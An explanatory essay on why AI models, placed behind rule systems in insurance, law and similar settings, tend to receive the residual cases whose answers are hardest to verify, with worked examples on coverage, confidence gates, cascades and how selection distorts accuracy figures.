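# Why AI gets deployed where its answers are hardest to verify

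## What rules can decide and what they leave over

Insurers, courts, hospitals and social media platforms make large numbers of similar decisions, and many such organisations divide the work between two kinds of software. Written rules decide the cases that fit them, and an artificial intelligence (AI) model handles some or all of the rest. This arrangement is cheap and keeps the clear cases predictable. However, the model receives only cases the rules could not settle, which are not a representative sample of the organisation's work and may be the ones where nobody can easily tell whether an answer is right.

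In a fictional example, an insurance office receives 10,000 claims in a month. Its rules settle 8,500 of them, and the other 1,500 go to a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to read documents and answer in words.

A rule here is a written condition that a computer can apply to facts already on record. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) gives a typical example, that claims above 500 francs need a receipt. A *codifiable case* is one that a written rule can decide from recorded facts, such as a claim for which the database holds the amount and shows whether there is a receipt. The *residue* is the 1,500 claims still open after the rules have run. The *gate* is the test that sorts the claims. This office uses a crude gate that sends the model whatever the rules cannot decide. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that one part of the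 system decides. The rules have a coverage of 85%, and the model has 15% if it decides every claim it receives. If it instead hands 300 of them to a claims officer, which is called *deferral*, its coverage drops to 12%.

Now suppose the manager wants to know how often the model is right. For every claim she checks, she needs an answer to treat as correct. That answer is the *ground truth*, and the procedure that supplies it is the *reference standard*. For a cracked windscreen, the reference standard could be a mechanic's inspection. For a dispute over whether a customer took reasonable care of a stolen bicycle, it might be a vote among three senior claims officers. The vote deserves less trust if the officers often disagree. *Inter-rater agreement* measures how often qualified people, judging separately, give the same answer. A claim on which they disagree even with the same information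 is a *contested case*.

Developers often compare models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of cases with a ground truth for each. The manager can learn little from a good benchmark score unless the benchmark resembles her office's cases. She needs *validation*, which means measuring a system's accuracy on cases like those it will decide in use. For this model, that means cases like the 1,500, not the 10,000. Even with the right kind of cases, she can misjudge the model's accuracy. If the office learns the true outcome only when a customer appeals, it will hear about wrongful refusals but almost never about wrongful payments. Any accuracy figure based on appeals then suffers from *verification bias*, the error that arises when people check the true outcomes of only some cases and don't choose them at random.

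### Two propositions

The idea that AI ends up where its answers are hardest to verify combines two claims. The first is that models tend to receive the cases that rules can't decide. The second is that answers to these cases are harder to verify than answers to cases that rules can decide.

The cases that rules leave over are not always hard to verify, and they do not always go to a model. Suppose the office's rules leave over only handwritten letters, which they cannot process but any clerk can read. If the model handles these letters, checking its work takes only a clerk's time. Or suppose the office sends its 1,500 open claims to experienced staff and uses the model to speed up the 8,500 easy ones. The open claims are still hard to verify, but the model is not deciding them.

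An answer that is hard to verify can still be right. The model could be right about all 1,500 claims even if the manager has no way to show it. A codifiable case can still go wrong, for example when a customer forges a receipt, but an auditor can at least rerun the rule on the same facts and see whether the office applied it correctly.

American law distinguishes codifiable cases from the rest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Timely claims payment*, a section on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, defines a "clean claim" as one that the agency can process without asking the provider or a third party for more information. Claims under review for medical necessity and claims from providers under investigation for fraud or abuse are not clean. State agencies must pay 90% of clean claims from individual and group practitioners within 30 days, but have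 up to 12 months to pay most other claims. They must also check every claim before payment, and much of this involves looking up whether the patient was eligible, whether the claim duplicates an earlier one and whether the sum exceeds a set rate. *Clean claim*, a glossary entry from the private insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas, defines the term as a claim that can go immediately through the claims computer system with no extra information or handling.

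Neither definition specifies who handles the other claims, and human staff may take them all. Engineering advice offers some support for the idea that models receive them. Handschuh and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of St. Gallen, catalogue thirteen ways of joining language models to rules, one of which, Division by Competence, resembles the fictional office. The rules return "true", "false" or "unknown" for each case, and only the unknowns go to a model or a person. Their worked example is more cautious than the office, because the model's verdict is only an advisory note to a human officer.

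This is evidence that engineers know the design and recommend it where rules cover most cases, but it doesn't show how many organisations use it. No one has yet measured how well the design works, and Handschuh and colleagues report only one demonstration run. They suggest measuring the share of cases handed on, the accuracy of the cases decided by rules, and the cost per decided case, but they don't include the model's accuracy on the cases the rules leave over.

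### Four ways into the residue

How hard it is to verify the cases that rules leave undecided depends on why they were left. There are four common reasons, and several can apply to the same claim.

Software may be unable to apply a clear rule when the facts are in free text. If an insurance policy covers burst pipes and excludes slow leaks, a computer cannot apply that rule to a customer's letter about a flooded kitchen until a person or a model turns the letter into the entry "burst pipe". Handschuh and colleagues call a model that does this a sensor. They have it return a word-for-word quotation with each fact, so that ordinary software can confirm that the quotation occurs in the document. They tested this on 376 documents from 100 agreements. A model working alone, at a low effort setting, produced a complete and exact list for none of six questions. When the model only read the documents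 and rules compiled the lists, the combination answered all ten questions correctly. These scores were possible because the documents contained the right answers.

A sarcastic comment such as "Lovely service, only took you seven months" will pass a filter that searches for insults, but nearly any reader will understand it at once. So a case can be easy to verify even when none of an organisation's rules can decide it. Checking it takes somebody's reading time, and there is some risk that a misreading will look plausible because it comes with a genuine quotation. Handschuh and colleagues would catch such misreadings with a second reader or a cross-check.

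Sometimes a claim lacks a fact that the rules need. Suppose a policy ended on 30 June and the claim form gives no date for the damage. A careful rule system marks the condition as "unknown" rather than failed. If the customer can supply the date, the office should ask for it. Rules can then decide the claim, and anyone can verify the result. In other cases, nobody can recover the fact. Whether a necklace was in the drawer on the night of a burglary has a true answer, but the office may never learn it. A model that pays or refuses such a claim is guessing, and nothing that happens later may ever correct the guess. Experts might even agree about what to do, but their agreement would not establish where the necklace was.

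Sometimes nobody has written a rule. The policy may predate electric scooters, for example, when a scooter battery sets fire to a hallway. Or the situation may be too rare to have justified drafting a rule. Answers in these cases may or may not be verifiable. If every experienced officer would treat the scooter like a faulty toaster, the office has a usable ground truth and could already write the rule. In Handschuh and colleagues' design, when the model keeps giving the same verdict on the same sort of case, that verdict becomes a candidate rule, which a person can adopt after checks, so less is left to the model over time.

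One consequence they do not pursue is that a well-run residue may get smaller and harder to verify at the same time. Cases leave the residue when someone could write an acceptable rule for them, so a growing proportion of those that remain should be cases no rule can settle. Turning practices into rules is also risky, because a model's repeated mistake looks just like a settled practice, and a rule would make the mistake permanent.

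Finally, the standard itself may be contested. The officers may all have read the letter and have every fact, yet disagree about whether leaving a bicycle unlocked for two minutes meets the policy's requirement of "reasonable care". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes two sources of such disagreement. A term can be ambiguous, with several distinct meanings, as "harmful" may refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, or it can be vague, with one meaning but no sharp boundary, like "tall". The paper excludes terms that have several possible senses but only one that is clearly correct. That exclusion is a good way to tell a contested case from a merely unreadable one, like that of the sarcastic customer, who meant only one thing.

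Organisations ask models to apply contested terms. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite platforms that have models label "hate speech", and an Iowa school district that in 2023 used ChatGPT to screen its entire library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", which a law prohibited. This can lead to what they call ambiguity collapse, in which a model picks one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. The person who receives the answer may have no sign that another meaning was possible.

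These are the hardest answers to verify, because more evidence does not help. The office can still have a panel vote and treat the result as ground truth. But then the model's score partly measures its agreement with that panel, and another panel might have voted differently.

How much of the model's work clerks can check depends on the mix of open claims, which the 15% coverage figure doesn't show. If 1,300 of the office's 1,500 open claims are unread letters, a few clerks could check most of the model's work. They couldn't do so, however much time they had, if those 1,300 claims depended on whether someone took reasonable care.

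### Hart's park and Polanyi's bicycle

Both propositions are older than language models. The best-known version of the idea that rules run out comes from the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into the public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word needs a core of settled meaning for people to communicate with it, and that around the core lies a "penumbra of debatable cases" where the word neither obviously applies nor obviously fails to. New inventions keep adding to the penumbra. Logic cannot decide these cases, because it only shows what follows once somebody has classified the roller skates, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".

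*Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020) tested whether dictionary definitions and data on common usage match how people actually understand words. Neither did so reliably, and the two differed dramatically from each other. Dictionaries tended to favour broad readings, while usage data favoured typical examples. A judge or a claims office can choose between these sources, but that choice then decides what the word means, which looking it up was supposed to do.

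Hart thought that some penumbral decisions are better than others, given the purposes a rule serves, even though no one can prove it. He also warned lawyers not to become preoccupied with the penumbra, since rules do have a core of clear cases and could not control anything without one. The same warning applies here, because 8,500 of the 10,000 claims are ordinary.

Rules can decide contested cases as if they were clear, so those cases are never left for judgment. Hart imagines a judge who fixes the meaning of "vehicle" mechanically, as anything normally used on land, able to carry a person and self-propelled. That test can be fully codified, but it bans an electric toy car and admits bicycles, whatever the rule was for. An insurer could likewise define "reasonable care" as locking the bicycle. Its rules would then cover more claims, but people would still disagree about some of the claims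 it counted as clear. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart, asked about a military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial, an example that *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts among many later variations. A rule that checks only the type of object would ban the truck without flagging the case as doubtful.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave another reason why rules leave some cases undecided, which is that people often cannot state what they know. His well-known phrase for this, from *The Tacit Dimension*, is "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) observes that a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and that people recognise a familiar face although any description of it would fit millions of others. Medical students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside.

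Conventional software follows explicit steps, so programmers cannot automate a task whose steps nobody can state. The economist David Autor named this limit Polanyi's paradox in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). He gives the example of identifying a chair, which a child can do easily. A rule that requires legs, arms, a seat and a back excludes many chairs, but a looser rule also includes tables. Machine learning offers a way round this limit because a program can infer the pattern from a large collection of labelled examples, the ground truth, without anyone writing the rule down. In 2014, before today's language models, some researchers suspected that such programs would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions.

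Polanyi's paradox explains why models receive cases that rules cannot decide, since machine learning is meant to handle them. It gives much less reason to expect the answers to be hard to verify, because anyone can look at a picture and see whether the program has found a chair. Hart's question of whether roller skates are vehicles gives a stronger reason. Nearly everyone would agree about the chair, but people disagree about roller skates, and a program trained on their answers to Hart's question would learn, at best, the majority view.

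## How cases are divided between rules, models and people

### Division by Competence, step by step

Handschuh and colleagues illustrate Division by Competence, the pattern that resembles the fictional insurance office, with three applications to a university programme. The rules admit Nora, who has a degree from St. Gallen and a C1 English certificate. They reject Tomas, who failed the C1 test. They do not settle the application from Yara, who has a degree from Bologna and a score of 7.0 on IELTS, a different English test.

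The St. Gallen software finds no C1 certificate in Yara's record, so it returns "unknown" and her file goes to the model. A system that treats anything missing from the record as false would reject her. The St. Gallen software treats missing information as false only where the program declares the record complete on the point in question. Under the pattern, every conflict between rules also goes to the model, such as when one rule admits an applicant and another rejects her.

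The model reads Yara's file and returns "likely", "unlikely" or "unclear", with a reason. The file then goes to an admissions officer, who makes the decision with the model's reason attached as a note. If the call to the model fails, the note records the failure, so the officer cannot mistake it for a sign that the model found no problem. The rules therefore decide two thirds of the cases, the officer decides one third and the model decides none, although it read the only difficult file. The officer is a safeguard only if she sometimes overrules the model's answer.

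The last step turns recurring verdicts into candidate rules. A counter might show, for example, that the model has rated every applicant with an IELTS score of 7.0 as "likely". A model then drafts the rule, and a checking program runs the draft against cases the model has not seen. A draft passes if no test case fails and nothing that worked before has stopped working. All five trials of the drafting step ended with a rule that passed the hidden cases, but they did not test the counting of verdicts.

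The counter tracks the model's verdicts, which is odd because the officer's decisions are better evidence of what the university accepts. If the officer overruled the model on every IELTS file, the count would still support the model's view. The sample program for the pattern has no counter, and it would treat an applicant as decided even if one rule admitted her and another rejected her. The program therefore shows how unknowns reach the officer, but not how the system handles conflicts or how the set of rules grows.

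Without a direct measurement of the pattern, the closest evidence from Handschuh and colleagues is a comparison of a model working alone with a model and rules working together. On a clean review of five documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents, against 0.72 for the combination, and took a third of the time. In simulated intake interviews of up to 48 questions, a model with the rules in its prompt got at least 58 of 60 right, against 60 of 60 for the combination. The model's score fell to 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96, and 45 of its 50 errors at those two lengths were unsafe. The combination was right in all 770 of its runs.

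Most of these cases were synthetic, so the break-even point of 64 questions may not hold elsewhere, but the results suggest that an organisation with few rules and clean documents has little reason to divide its cases. It could send everything to the model, which would then receive a representative sample of the work. The selection effect occurs only if an organisation has some reason to keep its rules.

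### Three gates

If an organisation sends cases to the model only when no rule applies, it can usually see why a particular case went there. Yara's file went to the model because no rule covered her test. But the lack of a rule is weak evidence of how hard a case is. One more rule, equating IELTS scores with levels such as C1, might settle the language question for every future applicant. This approach also misses cases that a rule decides wrongly, such as Fuller's war memorial.

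Another common gate uses a score. Suppose the insurance office has a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, and it estimates the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The office pays claims that score below 0.1, refuses those above 0.9 and passes the rest on. This amounts to testing confidence, because a fraud probability of 0.05 means the classifier is 95% confident that the claim is honest. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the system keeps a model's answer to a question *q* if the confidence *c(q)* is at least a threshold λ, and otherwise passes the question on. A lower λ saves money but lets more mistakes through.

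Developers use this gate in cascades, in which a small language model answers first and a larger one takes the questions it is unsure about. Content moderation systems have their own versions. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) describes cascades as the dominant way to trade quality against cost in production. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 for scoring educational assessments. For each model family, it chose the cheapest threshold that kept kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, within 0.02 of the large model's result. This cut costs by 49% with GPT models, 76% with Claude and 81% with Gemini. The paper chose the thresholds on the same data it used to measure these results. A cross-check found that this made little difference, but a school would need a separate set of scored answers to choose its own threshold.

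A gate of this kind works only if the model's confidence is low on the cases it gets wrong. Suppose a small model would get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and passes 200 on. If its confidence is unrelated to its errors, those 200 will contain about 20 of the errors, and 80 wrong answers will go out. If its confidence tracks its errors well, the 200 might contain 80 of them, and only 20 will go out. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measures this relationship as the covariance between passing a question on and the small model being wrong, and treats that covariance as a strong indicator of how well a cascade works. The larger model's errors were much less related to which questions the small model passed on. This is mildly reassuring, because it means that questions that are hard for a small model need not be hard for a larger one. However, the questions tested had known answers.

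Handschuh and colleagues warn that the gate "must never be the model's own confidence". One reason, given in *Conformal Cascade*, is that confidence thresholds have a well-documented calibration problem. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In the paper's method, the user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the system uses cases with known answers to compute which answers remain plausible at that rate. The cascade accepts an answer only if it is the only one left. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) instead compares several outputs and passes the question on if their meanings differ. This method matched or beat the large models' quality with 40% of the computation.

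The warning conflicts with common practice less than it seems to. Handschuh and colleagues would also accept a gate based on a model's measured precision at a particular task, so their objection is to confidence that nobody has checked. But checking it requires cases with known answers, which are scarce in the part of the residue that matters most here. Agreement between outputs doesn't solve this problem. If five runs of a model all interpret "reasonable care" the same way, the stolen bicycle will pass as an easy case, even though three claims officers would disagree about it.

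Sometimes a model sees a case only because a person decides to ask for help, as when a judge consults a chatbot. A claims officer might ask because a case is hard, or only because the letter is long. She leaves no record of the cases she didn't ask about, and she won't ask for help with a difficulty she hasn't noticed.

Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, which linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their usage, gives some evidence of what people choose to hand over to AI. Managers were 23% of respondents, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other things, since many respondents said AI lacks judgment and management ability. People with at least 15 years of experience estimated the share of their work that AI can do at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. OpenAI's *From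 assistance to execution* (2026) found that six months after adoption, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives.

These figures are evidence against the idea that people pass their hardest decisions to AI. Experienced staff seem to keep many judgment calls. If beginners ask AI the most, many of their questions may be hard only for a beginner, and a senior colleague could check the answers. But the survey covers frequent users of one company's products who chose to respond, and they may not handle judgment calls the way they report.

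### Why the leftover cases go to a model

Letting rules decide first saves money on model calls and keeps the proofs that rules can supply. The money saved is often too little to be a strong argument. At 0.72 cents each, 10,000 document reviews would cost less than a clerk earns in a day. In the long simulated interviews, combining rules with a model lost its cost advantage once Handschuh and colleagues counted the provider's discount on repeated input. Longer documents and larger models can make calls much more expensive, which is why cascades exist. For most offices, though, calls are so cheap that their price is a stronger reason to replace people with models than to keep rules.

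Audit duties are a stronger reason to keep rules. Handschuh and colleagues recommend combining rules with a model when a decision must come with a proof or an audit trail, or when some actions must never happen. Their software also stores every model answer with its date, prompt and inputs, so an auditor can replay the run. A replay can confirm that a rule was applied correctly, but for a model's assessment it shows only the inputs and the output, not whether the answer was right. An organisation that takes its audit duties seriously will therefore move as many cases as it can to rules, leaving the model with the cases where even a complete audit trail proves least about whether the answer was right.

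The remaining reason is that no other software can do the job. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) calls writing down legal rules with all their exceptions "a monumental undertaking" in complex domains. Systems that combine models with rules do well in narrow areas, such as sentencing guidelines, but struggle with the full ambiguity of legal reasoning. An organisation that wants to automate the rest has to use a model. It could also use people, as most organisations did until recently, so it has no alternative only when it lacks the staff, money or time to do so.

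A single case can also be divided between rules and a model. In one example from *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, a model finds the jurisdictions and dates of two conflicting statutes, and a rule then applies the maxim that a specific law overrides a general one. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) lays out a legal test for online hate speech as a fixed tree of questions and has a model answer only those whose terms have no settled boundary. The rest follows mechanically. This makes the uncertain step easier to find than if a model judged the whole post. But if that step is contested, so is the verdict, even if every other step is certain. Coverage figures also become less informative, because the rules and the model both contribute to every decision.

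### The reverse design

An organisation can also do the opposite and have AI handle the easy cases while people take the rest. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a version with two models. A cheap model answers if its confidence is high enough and its uncertainty is low enough. If its confidence is too low, a larger model takes over. If the uncertainty is too high, the system leaves the case to a person.

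Some companies reorganise work along these lines. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. One approach, quoted in the headline of Cawley's TechRadar article (2026) about the findings, was to "shift people's jobs toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish". *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that hiring managers there increasingly value autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. This evidence doesn't show how often companies choose the reverse design for deciding cases, but it does show that they can use a model without sending it the hard part.

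The reverse design makes the model's work much easier to check. Suppose a model clears 8,500 easy insurance claims and gets 1% of them wrong. The office will miss all 85 errors if it reviews only the claims the model passed on. But a clerk can take a random sample of the 8,500 and quickly establish the right answer for nearly every claim in it, which she couldn't do for disputes about reasonable care. The main danger is that the model will wrongly treat a contested claim as clear, so that it never reaches the people who would have argued about it.

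Automating only the easy claims saves less work than their number suggests. Suppose a claims officer needs 4 minutes for an easy claim and 30 for a hard one. The 8,500 easy claims then take about 567 hours a month, and the 1,500 hard ones take 750. Automating the easy claims removes 85% of the cases but only 43% of the work. Any further savings have to come from the hard claims. An organisation may therefore start by automating only the easy claims and gradually come to use AI on the hard ones, without ever deciding that the model is good at them.

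The choice of design depends first on the form of the easy cases. If the facts are already in a database, rules can clear these cases cheaply and with proofs, and a model would add little. If even the simplest claims arrive as letters, rules can't clear them alone, and the reverse design makes more sense. The choice also depends on what kinds of cases remain. A model is a reasonable choice for unread letters, because a clerk can check its readings. The case for people is stronger when standards are disputed, especially if a mistake is hard to undo or somebody has to answer for the decision. An office can also combine the designs, using rules where they are sufficient, a model for whatever it has been shown to read well, and officers for the disputes.

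### What people use AI for

A great deal of AI use is in software development, which is evidence against the idea that AI generally ends up where its answers are hardest to verify. In Anthropic's June report, computing and mathematical occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude usage but only 4% of US employment. The Decoder, reporting on Anthropic's data from February 2026, put coding at 35%, the largest of any use. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work (an agent is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a file system). They found that the largest share of tasks in every group of users related to software, and they call the field's outputs "comparatively easy to verify". A programmer can run the code and see whether it passes its tests.

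Software counts against only one of the two propositions behind the selection effect. Nobody can write down complete rules for turning a customer's wishes into a working program, or for recognising a chair, but the results of both tasks are often easy to check. Companies have good reason to start with such work because they can tell whether the model is useful.

Software that can be tested isn't always tested properly. Tests only cover the behaviour that their writers thought of, and people have limited time to read what agents produce. By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as employees. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, more than nine in ten organisations used AI to help with coding, and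 42% trusted agents to lead development work with human oversight. As output grows, this oversight will presumably depend more on automated tests and less on reading.

Software's apparent dominance also depends on how use is measured. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens (the small units of text that models process) that business customers generated with Codex and ChatGPT, but only 17.3% of these customers' active users had used Codex in the previous 28 days. Agents such as Codex write a lot, so counting tokens gives their users more weight. In Anthropic's June report, code and other technical work made up only about a sixth of outputs from the company's chat product and Cowork, its agent product. Explanations were the most common output at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%. These figures exclude Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

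Other studies find a wide spread of uses. TechInformed describes an OpenAI analysis that sorted 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task and found that no single application dominated. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* covers an older, 2025 study of consumer accounts, in which more than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work. Programming was a small share, and writing was a much more common request at work.

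Use is also spreading to fields where testing is harder, such as law, where no test suite can establish that a contract clause will hold up in a dispute. OpenAI found that the number of weekly Codex users at its business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments between February and August 2026, 41-fold in recruiting and fivefold in engineering. The legal departments may have started with very few users, in which case the multiples exaggerate the change. If they went from 10 users to 1,080 while engineering went from 10,000 to 50,000, engineering would still have gained far more users. But faster growth in legal and recruiting than in engineering is what we would expect from the selection effect.

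All of these figures come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which sell the products and can observe only their own customers. The figures are good evidence that software is a leading use, since both companies find this in separate data, but much weaker evidence about AI use as a whole. An independent survey could well find a different mix.

### What usage figures leave out

Usage figures sort conversations by occupation, task or output, but the selection effect concerns differences between cases of the same kind. A claims officer's question about a cracked windscreen and one about whether a customer took reasonable care of a bicycle would both count as insurance work. The figures for 1,000 such conversations could look the same whether they covered a random selection of the office's claims or its 1,000 worst disputes.

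Even detailed studies of one profession don't show which cases within an activity people give to AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis accounted for 33.7% of 207,049 Claude sessions by researchers, although Anthropic estimated that researchers spend only 27.6% of their time on it. Researchers therefore use Claude disproportionately for data analysis, but the figures don't distinguish routine calculations from analyses on which statisticians would disagree.

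Some measures come closer to difficulty. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) uses Claude's answers to questions about anonymised transcripts to estimate how complex the tasks were and how often Claude succeeded. But complex tasks aren't always the ones people disagree about. A long tax calculation can have one right answer, while the question about the bicycle takes a single sentence. Claude's rating of its own success is also least useful on contested cases, where it adds one more opinion to those of the officers. The June report estimates how much users leave to Claude's judgment, and the scores are high for websites, games and presentations. These tasks allow many acceptable results, and customers can usually tell whether they like what they get.

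The logs also omit the cases that never reached a model. To show that hard cases go to AI more often than easy ones, a researcher would need to know how many of each kind the rules and the staff had settled. An insurance office could find this out from its own files by drawing a random sample of all its claims and having two officers judge each one separately. It could then compare how often the officers disagree about claims that went to the model with how often they disagree about the rest.

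## Why overall accuracy says little about the cases the model decides

An accuracy figure is an average over a particular mix of cases. Suppose the insurance office tests its language model on all 10,000 of the month's claims before putting it to work. The model gets 98% of the 8,500 easy claims right and 70% of the 1,500 in the residue. To find the overall accuracy, the office multiplies the accuracy in each group by that group's share of the claims and adds the results:

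0.85 × 98% + 0.15 × 70% = 93.8%

In the office, rules settle the easy claims before the model receives any, and the model is right on 70% of the claims it does receive. An auditor who sampled the whole month's claims would accurately report about 94%, because the sample would include the claims settled by rules. A developer who tested the model on a benchmark of clear cases would also accurately report 98%, but the model doesn't receive such cases in the office.

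The manager can't work out the model's accuracy on the residue, the claims it will decide, from its overall accuracy. An overall accuracy of 93.8% is compatible with anything from 58.7% to 100% on the residue. The low end assumes the model made no mistakes on the easy claims, and the high end assumes it got 92.7% of them right. With a smaller residue, she learns even less. If only 5% of claims were left over, a model could get every one of them wrong and still score 95% overall.

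She would also struggle to notice a decline. If the model's accuracy on the residue fell from 70% to 60%, overall accuracy would drop by 1.5 percentage points, which she could easily attribute to chance.

### Better rules can make the model look worse

Suppose the office now writes rules for a third of the residue, 500 claims about delayed luggage. The model had been getting 475 of these right, or 95%. It had been getting 1,050 of all 1,500 claims in the residue right, so it gets 575 of the remaining 1,000 right. Its accuracy has fallen from 70% to 57.5%, although the model hasn't changed. If the new rules decide the luggage claims at least as well as the model did, the office makes no more mistakes than before.

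Then the office buys a better model, which gets 62% of the remaining 1,000 claims right. The model's recorded accuracy falls from 70% to 62% over the year, even though both the rules and the model have improved. An office could also meet an accuracy target for its model by deleting rules, because the model would then receive more easy claims. To compare two models or two years fairly, the office has to test on the same claims each time or report accuracy separately for each kind of claim.

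### When selection makes answers more reliable

A gate can also help the model. Suppose the office asks the model whether each claim is fraudulent, and the model flags 90% of fraudulent claims (its *sensitivity*) and clears 90% of honest ones (its *specificity*). If 5% of claims are fraudulent, then in a batch of 1,000 the model flags 45 of the 50 fraudulent claims and 95 of the 950 honest ones, so only 45 of its 140 flags are right.

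That share, 32%, is the model's *positive predictive value*. It depends on the *prevalence* of fraud, meaning the share of claims that are fraudulent:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Now suppose the insurer first uses the rules to pay many of the plainly honest claims, so that 40% of the claims reaching the model are fraudulent. A batch of 1,000 contains 400 frauds, of which the model flags 360, and 600 honest claims, of which it flags 60. Of the claims it flags, 86% are now fraudulent. The model is the same and its accuracy is 90% in both batches, but a flagged claim is much more likely to be fraudulent in the second.

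However, the model's clearances become less reliable. The *negative predictive value*, the share of cleared claims that are honest, falls from 99.4% (855 of 860) to 93.1% (540 of 580). Whether the office is better off depends on how it uses the answers. If the office investigates flagged claims, a smaller share of the people it investigates will be innocent. If it pays every cleared claim without further review, it will pay 40 fraudulent claims in each batch of 1,000 that reaches the model, up from 5.

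This calculation assumes that the model can tell fraudulent claims from honest ones equally well whatever mix of claims it receives, which is often false. In 1978 the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein examined why some diagnostic tests had disappointed doctors after a promising start. One reason was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients. Almost any test looks good if it only has to distinguish people with advanced disease from healthy volunteers. It will do worse on the patients doctors need it for, who may have early disease or a different illness with similar symptoms. Medical researchers call this problem *spectrum bias*.

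The office's rules can create the same problem. Suppose the rules are to refuse claims with receipts from shops that don't exist and pay claims with perfect paperwork. That leaves the model to decide whether customers added 20% to the price of a real television. A model that was 90% sensitive and 90% specific on all claims might be 60% sensitive and 75% specific on these. The table compares the results.

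| Claims the model receives | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right | Clearances that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims, 5% fraudulent | 90% | 90% | 32% | 99.4% | 90% |
| 40% fraudulent, no harder to judge | 90% | 90% | 86% | 93.1% | 90% |
| 40% fraudulent, harder to judge | 60% | 75% | 62% | 74% | 69% |

Even on the harder claims, a flag is more likely to be right than it was on the full stream, because fraud is so much more common. But this depends on the rules removing mainly honest claims. If they also remove most of the blatant frauds, prevalence may not rise. At 5% prevalence, with the lower sensitivity and specificity, only 11% of the model's flags would be right. A manager therefore needs to know which claims the rules removed, not just how many are left, to predict how selection will affect her model.

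### Risk and coverage

When a model can decline cases, its accuracy also depends on how many it declines. Testers show this with a *risk-coverage curve*. They rank the cases by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, and add them one at a time. At each point, coverage is the share of cases included so far, and risk is the error rate among them. If the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, risk starts low and rises as coverage grows.

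Suppose the office's model happens to be most confident about the 8,500 easy claims. The risk is then 2% at a coverage of 85%, and 6.2% once the model decides everything. The second figure doesn't look alarming, because it still includes all the easy claims. The error rate among the last 15% of claims is much higher:

(6.2% − 0.85 × 2%) ÷ 0.15 = 30%

When a developer advertises 2% errors at 85% coverage, the 2% applies only to the claims that the model decides rather than passes on. That figure is the right one for an office where the model decides only the easy claims. An office that first settles the easy claims by rules and gives the rest to the model needs the error rate on hard claims. That rate is the hardest to measure, because contested claims may have no ground truth.

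### Forecasting 102,721 lawsuits

Civil lawsuits are a real example in which the result of every case is known. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast whether the plaintiff in a lawsuit would win, lose or settle. They used 102,721 cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states, with 835,190 filings and orders. A language model extracted facts from each document, and a separate statistical model used these facts, the results of similar earlier cases, and the records of the judges and law firms to estimate the probability of each outcome. The researchers trained the statistical model on the oldest 80% of cases and tested it on the newest 20%, making a new forecast at each filing from only what was on the record by then.

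The forecasts were right for 61% of the documents in the test, compared with 45% for always guessing "settlement". Forecasts that gave a win or a loss a probability above 90% were right 95 to 97% of the time, but only one document in twenty received such a forecast. In the middle of the probability range, about half of the forecasts were right.

A law firm that read only about the confident forecasts would greatly overestimate the model's accuracy. Yet excluding those forecasts lowers the accuracy only slightly. If 5% of the forecasts are right about 96% of the time and the overall figure is 61%, the other 95% must be right about 59% of the time. In the fictional insurance office, removing the easy claims cut the model's accuracy from 93.8% to 70%. The drop is smaller here because there are so few easy cases to remove. This may be because, as economists have long argued, people tend to settle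 clear disputes or never bring them to court, and the study includes only disputes that somebody filed.

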